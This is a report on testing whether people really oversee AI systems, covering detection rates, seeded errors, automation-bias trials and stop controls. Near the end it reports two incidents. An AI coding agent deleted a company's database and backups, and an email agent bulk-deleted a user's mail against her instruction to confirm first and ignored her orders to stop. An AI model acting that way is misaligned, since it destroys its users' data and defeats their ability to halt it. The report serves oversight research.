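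Now suppose the supplier improves the software so that it misses only 2% of bleeds, or 20 a year. Because the doctors seldom see it go wrong, they check less carefully, and the bleeds it still misses may be harder to spot. They now catch only 20% of the misses. Harm falls to 8 patients a year even though the doctors catch only 4 errors instead of 56.

| Invented case | AI misses | Doctors catch | Later checks recover | Patients harmed |
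| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI misses 8%, doctors catch 70% | 80 | 56 | 12 | 12 |
| AI misses 8%, doctors catch 40% | 80 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| AI misses 2%, doctors catch 20% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| AI misses 8% again, doctors still catch 20% | 80 | 16 | 32 | 32 |

The improved system is safer, but human control over it is weaker. A hospital that had claimed "at most 12 patients a year come to harm" could keep its claim even if the doctors caught none of the misses, since 10 patients a year would then come to harm. A hospital that had claimed "doctors catch at least 70% of the misses" would have to withdraw its claim.

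Most patients would choose the improved software, and they would be right to. But the hospital can no longer cite its doctors as a serious safeguard. Its argument now depends on the software's low miss rate, so it needs its strongest evidence for that rate.

The bottom row of the table shows why the loss of control still matters. If a new scanner or a faulty update pushes the miss rate back up to 8%, doctors who have stopped looking will not catch the extra errors, and 32 patients a year will come to harm. That is almost three times as many as at the start, even though the software is no worse than it was then. Human control is partly insurance against being wrong about the AI, and counting harm in years when the software works well does not measure that benefit.

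Counts of harm also vary by chance. Even if an average of 12 patients a year came to harm, the count would be 8 or fewer in about one year in six, and a hospital could easily mistake such a year for an improvement. It would be very unlikely to confuse catching 4 errors with catching 56, provided it could find out how many errors there were to catch, for instance by planting them.

The formula counts every unrecovered miss as one harmed patient and leaves out false alarms. Its recovery rate must come from cases the doctors missed, because the next reader may well miss a bleed that both the software and the doctor missed.

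### Who watches whom

The formula has one term for what doctors catch and another for what later checks recover, so whoever writes the safety case has to know who does what. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework after a 2025 seminar of psychologists, lawyers, computer scientists and others. It separates a "task layer" from an "oversight layer".

The task layer is the work itself. For head scans, it consists of the search for bleeding, the software, the doctors who use it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer has its own people, tools and rules for monitoring that work and stepping in. In the paper's example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the software's performance over time.

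One person can fill both roles. A radiologist who uses the software to read a scan is doing the task, and when she overrules its label she is overseeing it. This arrangement is realistic, but an author can easily count her twice, as the doctor who makes the diagnosis and as the safeguard against a wrong one. If she is working alone and misses a bleed, both protections fail at once.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by how quickly it works. Real-time oversight deals with the current case, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's report on a patient's scan. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, perhaps in a weekly or monthly review, and can lead the hospital to restrict the software or have it retrained. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use reports from patients to demand retraining.

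The slower kinds of oversight, like any retrospective review, come too late for the patient whose scan the software has just mislabelled, so all of the 70% in the invented hospital comes from real-time oversight. A good monthly review might reduce the AI's miss rate next year, but that is a different term in the formula. If a reviewer asks who would catch an error at three in the morning, the hospital can't answer by saying that it has an AI committee.

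The framework includes a form for documenting all this, which members of the team filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other, which is useful to know before deploying the system. But a form cannot show whether either overseer would notice an error, so the framework is better for stating the claim that people remain in control than for proving it.

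### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, the doctors in the hypothetical hospital contribute less after the software improves. With the old software, 12 patients a year were harmed, but 40 would have been if the doctors had caught no errors. The doctors therefore prevented harm to 28 patients a year with the old software, compared with 2 with the new software.

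Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, according to Gaube and colleagues, who rank them from least to most demanding:

- Handover: people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- Error detection: people notice inadequate output and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy: people overrule the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

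A claim of handover alone is too weak for the hospital's purpose, because the AI does not hand over a case when it is confident in a wrong label. Such a claim would not have covered most of the 80 misses.

Error detection fits much better, because the hospital's 70% is a claim of this kind. Gaube and colleagues make it depend on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. However, a doctor could meet this claim by declaring that every scan showed bleeding, which would catch all of the software's misses but also alarm 19,000 patients who had no bleed. The claim needs a limit on how often doctors overrule the software when it is right.

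Synergy would close the loophole, since it counts the harm that people do by interfering. But it isn't a stronger claim in every respect. Suppose a radiologist working without software would miss 100 of the 1,000 bleeds. The improved software alone misses 20, and the two together miss 16. The pair misses fewer bleeds than either alone, even though the radiologist catches only one in five of the software's errors. Gaube and colleagues also expect people to intervene on wrong outputs, and a radiologist who lets four in five through mostly fails to do that. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that "human and AI together beat either alone" when the human was adding very little.

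A claim of human control should state how often people detect the AI's errors and set a limit on how often they wrongly override it. Evidence that people and the AI perform better together than either does alone is useful, but it cannot replace the detection rate.

### Whether the overseer can act

Gaube and colleagues list the conditions that both monitoring and intervention require, and each suggests a way in which the hospital's claim could fail:

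- Relevant information must be available. The software might push scans it has cleared so far down the list that nobody opens them in time.
- The overseer must detect it. She might have four seconds per scan.
- She must interpret it correctly. She might see a faint smudge and dismiss it because the software found nothing.
- She must be capable of acting. A junior doctor might lack the permission, the skill or the nerve to overrule the label.
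- The intervention must be feasible. The patient might already have had the drug.

A hospital that neglects these conditions may create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests of whether human involvement has any substance: controllability, authority and contestability. He warns that without all three, a human in the loop can mask "de facto delegation", where the machine in effect makes the decision.

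Controllability broadly means that a person has the information, time and technical means to change the outcome, while authority means that she has real permission and practical power to use them. Crick writes that an override provides little assurance if people understand it poorly, the organisation discourages its use or there is no time to use it. A hospital can check most of this, for example by timing a doctor who is trying to stop a drug and finding out what happened to the last junior doctor who overruled the software.

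Contestability is the ability of the person affected by a decision to challenge it. That person may not know that an AI played a part. Even if they do, a general explanation of the system may not help them understand what happened in their own case, and they need an effective way to complain. Contestability can protect someone applying for a state benefit, because an appeal may correct an error before it does lasting damage, but a patient in the middle of a stroke has no time to appeal a decision based on a scan.

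Crick accepts that notice and redress serve a different purpose from technical intervention, but he wants both considered as parts of the same system. The hospital also has a practical reason to include notice and redress. A patient who knows that software labelled her scan can report a bleed that another hospital found later, and her report may lead staff to other patients. Contestability does little to improve the hospital's detection rate, but it can help with recovery.

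### Two ways to break the claim down

No single test can show that people remain in control, so whoever writes the safety case has to divide that claim into smaller ones. Habli and colleagues do this in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which has three levels. The top level covers whether it is ethical to use the AI at all, including who benefits and who bears the risk. Below that is an argument that the whole system, including the people who work with it, is safe both inside and outside its intended conditions. The bottom level contains arguments about the AI model and its data.

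The aim is to trace every technical requirement to a real-world danger. One example is an AI that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes of dose can seriously harm these patients. Doctors made large changes in 3% of cases, but the original model recommended them in 35%. To reduce this danger, the engineers adjusted the model's inputs, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which brought the figure down to 8%.

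In this scheme, human oversight is one of several ways to control risk in the system argument. It also depends on the ethical argument above it, because people are a weak safeguard if they cannot exercise their own judgment. This link is a strength, since engineers might otherwise never ask whether a junior doctor dares to disagree. But the main claim at the system level is about safety. The invented hospital could meet it with better software even if its doctors stopped catching errors, unless the safety case included a separate requirement for the doctors, as precise as the 95% for wildfires.

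Lee and colleagues supply templates that sort claims by their form instead. Applied to the head scans, the main types would look like this:

- Absolute: the software is acceptably safe for sorting emergency head scans.
- Marginal: sorting scans with the software is at least as safe as sorting them without it.
- Constrained: the software is safe for adults, on the two scanners that the hospital has tested.
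- Envelope-constrained: the software is safe within its tested limits, and when it goes beyond them it stops or hands over to a doctor.
- Capability-limited: the software cannot order a drug.

The hospital's claim about its doctors is a constrained claim with a numerical threshold. Lee and colleagues want any such claim to include the threshold or comparator, the standard that the evidence must meet, and the events that require a new check.

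The marginal claim needs the most care, as Lee and colleagues' case study shows. Governments often have two people score each bid for a public contract. In a pilot, the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5% and conclude that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one.

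That is reasonable as a claim about consistency, but it provides no evidence of human control. A reviewer who copied all the AI's scores would reduce the inconsistency to zero, so automation bias would make the result look better. Lee and colleagues measured agreement because a bid has no agreed correct score, which left them no errors to count. A hospital can't give that reason, because a later scan or operation can often show whether a patient was bleeding.

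The two methods work well together. An author can use the BIG argument to find everything the doctors' performance depends on, then use the templates to word each claim so that it can be shown to be false. For the invented hospital, this would produce one claim about total harm and one about the share of misses that doctors catch, each with its own threshold and conditions for withdrawal. When the software improves and the doctors' detection rate drops to 20%, the claim about harm still holds, but the hospital has to openly withdraw the claim about its doctors.

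## Testing whether people catch the AI's errors

If a hospital promises that its radiologists will notice at least 70% of the bleeds its software misses, it needs a test that could show they notice only 40%. Several of the usual tests could not reveal such a shortfall, however badly the radiologists did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from quick checklists to experiments. The quicker options mostly establish that an organisation has arranged for oversight.

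### From a checklist to a planted error

Suppose software in a hospital pharmacy proposes each drug's dose, and a pharmacist approves or changes it. An auditor with a checklist would check for items such as training and a stop button, which Langer and colleagues take directly from Article 14 of the AI Act. Such a checklist can show that control is missing, but not that it exists. If no pharmacist has permission to change a dose, for example, the claim of control fails and the auditor can stop.

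An inspection of the interface takes a little longer. The inspector sits at the pharmacist's screen and looks for the facts that would expose a wrong dose, such as the patient's weight and kidney function. The pharmacist can't notice a dose meant for somebody twice as heavy if the weight is missing, and she may not look at the weight even when it is displayed.

The hospital can learn from interviews what the job is like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know what their role was and how the AI reached its marks. A pharmacy manager who heard the same complaints would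 have good reason to redesign the job, but she still wouldn't know how many wrong doses got through.

The pharmacists couldn't tell her either, since people don't know about the errors they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

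Activity logs were little better as a guide to who had fixed the defect. People who fixed it did not type faster or move the cursor more than people who missed it. They spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A pharmacy that flagged staff for inactivity might well flag those who were checking the dose. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did so unreliably. Time spent was the best sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but repairing a defect also takes time.

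In a simulation, people work through prepared cases, some with wrong AI output, and the tester calculates a detection rate by counting how many wrong outputs they reject. The cases can include errors that would be too dangerous to plant in real work. But participants know they are being tested, and they aren't interrupted as they would be at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies that use artificial tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI in real settings.

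The strongest option is a seeded-error test in live work, where someone places known errors among the ordinary cases. Staff handle these cases at their usual pace and under their usual pressures, without knowing which ones are tests. This option also causes the most problems, which airports encountered long before hospitals had to consider them.

Langer and colleagues accept that experiments are expensive and require people who know how to run them, and that a result from one ward may not hold on another. Some errors also have no agreed right answer to score people against, as when the AI's fault is unfairness and definitions of fairness conflict. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. For a high-consequence decision, whether to run the experiment should depend on the possible harm instead, because a checklist does the most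 damage when its result is clear but the pharmacists are missing half of the wrong doses.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The rate at which staff overrule the AI is a poor substitute for a test, though organisations may be tempted to use it because many already record it. Suppose three pharmacies each change 20 of every 1,000 doses that their software proposes.

| Pharmacy | Wrong doses proposed | Wrong doses changed | Correct doses changed | Override rate | Detection rate |
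| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 20% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 0% |

Pharmacy A has excellent control, and pharmacy C's staff make things worse whenever they intervene. The override rate is the same because it doesn't account for how many of the proposals were wrong. A manager who sees the rate fall from 2% to 1% can't tell whether the software has improved or the staff have stopped checking its proposals.

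The figure becomes more useful if someone draws a random sample of the doses that staff accepted and checks them again from scratch. The second checker must not see the first pharmacist's decision. A second check of 500 accepted doses should turn up about 40 wrong ones in pharmacy B and none in pharmacy A.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out something important from a background that resembles it. Here, the signal is a wrong output. If the pharmacist queries a wrong dose, she scores a hit, and if she approves it, she misses. Querying a correct dose is a false alarm. Approving a correct dose is a correct rejection, so called because she rejects the idea that something is wrong.

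When a pharmacist is tested on catching wrong doses, her results depend on both her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong doses from right ones, and her bias, which is her readiness to call a dose wrong when she is unsure. A frightened pharmacist and a relaxed one may have the same sensitivity but very different biases.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed doses are wrong. The pharmacist queries 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 correct doses, so her hit rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 10%. Then a patient at another hospital dies of an overdose, and she becomes more suspicious. She now queries 95% of the wrong doses, but also 32% of the correct ones. She catches seven or eight more errors but raises about 200 more false alarms.

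The usual measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), shows whether she has become any better at the task:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Before the death, her d′ was 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Afterwards it is 1.64 + 0.47, also about 2.1. She can tell right from wrong doses as well as before, and the only change is that she needs less doubt before she phones.

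That may still be a sensible change, since a phone call does much less harm than an overdose. But the hospital should not present it as better oversight, and the doctors she keeps calling may soon stop taking her seriously. To raise her sensitivity, the hospital would have to give her something new, such as the missing weight, more time or better knowledge of the drug. Any test of detection therefore needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and the tester must report how often people flag each kind.

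### What happened when doctors got wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

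Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so most of the gap presumably came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so some doctors may have avoided the planted errors because they never saw them.

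The paper on the trial attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. Part of the gap may come from missing help, because a doctor who recognises a wrong recommendation and ignores it still lacks the help that a correct one would have given her.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's answer before and after the doctor saw the AI's. The 46 doctors, who worked in dermatology, made 736 decisions with a system that cites medical literature for its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would have missed.

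In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. The AI's citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the mistakes that came with them may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a test that plants only errors with poor citations would probably overestimate how well people catch the AI's errors.

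Other experiments have found doctors much harder to mislead. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Wrong AI advice made the public less accurate at telling moles from melanoma, but hardly affected the doctors. However, the doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. They had few right answers to abandon, so the experiment was a weak test of whether AI could mislead them. A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the doctors and relied on the AI more, which is better evidence that experience helps.

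*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Adopting the AI's errors caused harm in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right, but a safety case needs the number of AI errors as the denominator. The published percentages imply roughly 5,000 observations. If the AI was wrong in 1% of them, the pathologists adopted about a quarter of its errors, and if it was wrong in 10%, they adopted about one in forty.

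In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes from real consultations, some by doctors who had a chatbot's help and some by doctors who did not, and could not reliably tell them apart. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's content. The result is much weaker evidence that they would catch the chatbot's errors, because doctors who barely used it would also have written ordinary notes.

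The best-known experiment of this kind from before language models is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and a hospital would soon stop using a real product that made so many errors.

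### Do explanations, training or judging first help?

There is mixed evidence at best that a popular remedy, having the AI explain itself, helps people see when its reasoning is poor. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1 points when it came with an explanation in words, compared with 14.6 points when it was a bare prediction.

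The doctors in that experiment improved most with a prediction alone, a result that Zewe highlights for MIT News in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But their advantage over doctors who received explanations in words was about 8 points and could easily have arisen by chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a modest gain from explanations. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations, although 20 did worse with explanations. This is again overall accuracy, which can rise because people accept more good advice, even if they catch no more of the bad.

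A warning may work better than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital that relied on the traffic light would need to know what its doctors do when the light is green and the recommendation is wrong, which is likely to happen when all the models tend to make the same mistake.

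Regulators accept training more often than any other remedy, but the trial in Pakistan is a reason not to rely on it, since 20 hours of training did not prevent a large loss. The trial can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill at the task was related to catching errors. Beginners at Python resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the percentages are imprecise, but the results suggest that a pharmacy should worry more about its staff's knowledge of the drugs than their knowledge of the software.

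Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's also seems sensible. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge first or to see the AI first, and final accuracy was about the same either way. However, seeing the AI first increased the share of participants who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, by 19 points among doctors who received explanations in words. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That conclusion goes further than the results, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions and would have got most of those cases wrong anyway.

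Even so, recording a first answer is useful because the hospital can then count how often its staff abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one, as Chanda and colleagues did, and can do so every day instead of only during a test. Recording it takes time, and the method fails if the AI decides which cases people see.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these experiments, the AI makes errors far more often than in real work. It was wrong in half of the cases that the doctors in Pakistan saw, and in 30% of the mammography readers' cases after the first ten. If a good system makes one error in a hundred cases, its users may go for days without seeing a mistake.

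People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it appears in fields such as radiology and airport screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because voting helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and these students were more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

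The same team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app where users compete to label medical images. One image in three had a known answer, and users learned at once whether they were right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells throughout but raised more false alarms. In signal detection terms, the feedback mainly shifted their bias toward calling cells cancerous.

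A different method reduced misses with far fewer false alarms. The researchers asked users how likely it was that a cell was cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no, then averaged nine people's answers and corrected the averages statistically. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% when nine people voted yes or no, and false alarms were about 3%. Few emergency departments have nine doctors to spare for each scan, but a hospital could use the method to label the cases for a test.

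None of these people was checking an AI, so we are inferring that rare AI errors are harder to catch for the same reason. Dissanayake and colleagues offer some direct support. Programmers caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. The second group contained only six people, but the pattern is worrying because in real use there may be hundreds of faultless cases between errors.

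A test with many planted errors changes the behavior it is meant to measure. If a third of the cases are wrong, staff come to expect errors and look harder than they would in normal work. The tester should keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, even though this makes the test much slower.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports have run seeded-error tests for decades. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software shows her that it was fictional, and she can then inspect the real bag. If she misses it, the software alerts her. Over thousands of bags, the airport can calculate each screener's hit rate. The fictional threats also keep screeners alert, because a screener might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb.

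The method has well-known limits. The library of pictures is finite, so screeners begin to recognise them. An inserted object may also look slightly wrong, with an odd edge or an impossible position in the bag, and screeners can learn to spot the fakes. A high score on guns is weak evidence that screeners would catch an unfamiliar kind of bomb. If managers punish misses, screeners can protect themselves by stopping more bags, so the airport must also track false alarms. The fakes also help keep screeners alert, so the hit rate applies only while the airport continues to use them.

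A pharmacy could copy the method by entering a fictional patient for whom the software appears to propose a wrong dose. It should use errors that the software has really made, because an invented error, such as a hundred times the normal dose, would be too easy to catch. But the test can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and those that nobody has noticed are likely to be the hardest to catch. The measured detection rate is therefore probably too high.

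These tests also raise ethical problems. A real patient may wait while the pharmacist deals with a fictional one, and a planted overdose must never reach a ward. Someone who is not being tested has to know which cases are planted and be able to stop the drug from leaving the pharmacy. Staff should know that the pharmacy runs such tests, but not when. Managers will understandably want to suspend the tests on the busiest nights, but then the results will not cover those nights.

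### How many errors to plant

Staff who catch every planted error may have been lucky, and could still miss others. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch n errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a given limit, the tester needs to plant enough errors to make that chance 5% or less when m equals the limit. With a miss rate of 30%, the chance of catching nine in a row is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so catching all nine supports a claim that the miss rate is under 30%.

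| Planted errors, with no misses | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence | Time needed at one a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Under 30% | 9 days |
| 299 | Under 1% | About 10 months |
| About 30,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | About 82 years |

For small miss rates, a handy approximation is that the rate is under 3 divided by the number of errors caught.

A very short test is also unfair to good staff. Pharmacists who catch 90% of errors have a 39% chance of catching nine in a row, so a hospital that demanded a perfect score would usually fail them. It is better to plant more errors and allow some misses. If staff catch 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which barely supports a claim that they catch at least 70%. If they catch 75, the lower end of the interval falls to about 65%, so the test doesn't support the claim even though the score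 is above 70%.

These calculations assume that each planted error is an independent, representative trial. If only two of twelve pharmacists check a hundred planted errors, the results are weak evidence about the other ten. The type of error matters as much as who checks it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of hidden defects that programmers resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a tester could have reported a very low or a fairly high detection rate by choosing the tasks. If the safety case covers night shifts or a particularly dangerous kind of error, the test needs enough planted errors to measure detection separately for each.

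For rare and grave decisions, a direct test cannot show that an overseer would miss fewer than one AI error in 10,000. If planted errors make up 1% of the cases, a department with 20,000 cases a year would need about 150 years to plant the 30,000 required for such a test. An organisation that makes such a decision only a few times a year could not plant even nine without the fictional decisions outnumbering the real ones. It could run more simulations, but the participants would expect something to go wrong.

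An author can still show that overall risk is low by combining a modest claim about people with a strong one about the AI. If the AI errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases and staff miss fewer than 30% of those errors, then fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases end in an undetected error. Supporting the claim about staff takes as few as nine planted errors, while supporting the claim about the AI takes about 3,000 representative cases with known answers and no mistakes by the AI. A hospital can find that many head scans in its archive, but no army has enough nuclear alerts to test an AI this way.

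## Testing whether people can stop the AI and undo the harm

A pharmacist who notices that the software has proposed a wrong dose still has to prevent it from being given, or get it stopped if a nurse has already started it. A seeded-error test usually ends when somebody raises the alarm, so the hospital needs further tests of whether staff then prevent or stop the dose.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) gives two technical conditions for controlling an AI system. The system must show its state to its controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. TS 8200 reasonably calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A stop button makes control possible, but a hospital still has to show that a nurse can reach it in time.

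### Four ways to intervene

The AI Act and the draft European standard on oversight both list four actions an overseer may have to take: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, or bring the system to a safe state. An organisation can be good at one of these and bad at another, so each needs its own test.

To disregard an AI's proposed dose, a pharmacist needs permission to work without it, the patient's weight and kidney function, and enough skill to calculate the dose herself. She also needs software that lets her continue without accepting the proposal. The hospital can test this by hiding the proposal in a sample of simulated cases and recording whether she reaches a safe dose in time. The tester should also look for effects that the output had before anyone saw it. For example, a doctor can ignore an AI's "no bleeding" label on a scan, but the label may already have moved the scan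 down the queue.

To override the AI's dose, the pharmacist needs permission to enter her own, and the new dose has to reach every device and record that used the old one. Otherwise, she might correct the dose on her screen while the bedside pump keeps delivering the original. A good test would have the most junior person on the night shift enter a correction, then check that it reaches a pump with no patient attached. The test should run past the next automatic update, in case the software restores its own dose.

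Reversing an output can be as easy as cancelling an order on a computer, but recalling a drug from six wards takes a list of where it went, the authority to instruct those wards, and people to collect it. The tester can plant a fault that affects a known number of fictional patients and count how many cases the staff trace and correct.

Undoing an AI's action often depends on having an undamaged copy of whatever it changed. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud provider let a single command delete the data without confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports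 a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which also cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. An auditor who only asked whether PocketOS had backups would have missed this problem, but deleting a practice database and trying to restore it would have exposed it in an afternoon.

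The last of the four is moving to a safe state. TS 8200 counts an uncertain state as unsafe, which is sensible because a nurse who doesn't know whether the pump has stopped has to assume it hasn't. To reach a safe state, people need a stop control that works while the system is misbehaving, permission to use it without finding a manager, and a plan for half-finished work. The obvious test is to stop the system in the middle of a task and see where the scans, orders and patients end up.

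A stop control can fail even for an expert. In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, although she had told it to "confirm before acting" (Krebs on Security, 2026). A screenshot posted by Willison (2026) shows that she could see the commands as they ran, so the system met the first of TS 8200's conditions. It failed the second because it kept deleting email while she ordered it from her phone to stop, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her orders seem to have been chat messages, which could work only if the agent processed and followed them. A stop control should cut the system's power or permissions even if the system doesn't follow instructions.

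In both incidents the AI acted by itself, whereas in an AI-assisted decision a person approves the step first. But a pharmacist who has approved a wrong dose still depends on the same stop controls and backups.

### When stopping is not safe

A hospital can switch off its stroke software in a second, but that doesn't make the patient safe. If a clot is blocking an artery, he loses brain tissue until he is treated. The hospital can't plan to stop everything in every case, because withholding the clot-dissolving drug is right for a patient with a bleed but harms one with a clot.

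The insulin pump in AESIA's guide raises a similar problem. Stopping the pump prevents it from delivering an overdose, and the patient will probably be fine for a short while, but someone with type 1 diabetes could be dangerously ill after a night without insulin. The safety case must specify how long the pump can safely stay off and what takes over afterwards. The pump might fall back to a low, fixed dose that a doctor chose in advance, and sound an alarm so the patient can switch to injections. For systems like this, the safe state is another way of doing the job, and the hospital has to test whether people can do it.

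Whether a decision is reversible can also depend on when staff act. They can cancel a drug order without consequence until the nurse starts the drip. After that, they can stop the rest of the dose and may have an antidote, but they can't take back what is already in the patient's blood. The author should find the point of no return for each decision, because it determines which tests matter most. If staff can fully repair a mistake the next morning, a slow and thorough recovery is good enough. If they can't, somebody has to disregard the output, override it or stop the system before that point, and the author needs to know how long they have.

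### The time budget

People can prevent irreversible harm only if:

time to alarm + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose a pharmacist approves a wrong proposal and a nurse starts a drip so strong that it will permanently damage the patient's heart after 60 minutes. A monitor sounds an alarm after 5 minutes. The nurse is with someone else and takes 10 minutes to notice it, then another 10 to work out that the cause is the dose and not the illness. By then, stopping the drip is no longer enough, so a doctor takes 5 minutes to choose an antidote, and staff take 20 to fetch and give it.

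5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 50 minutes

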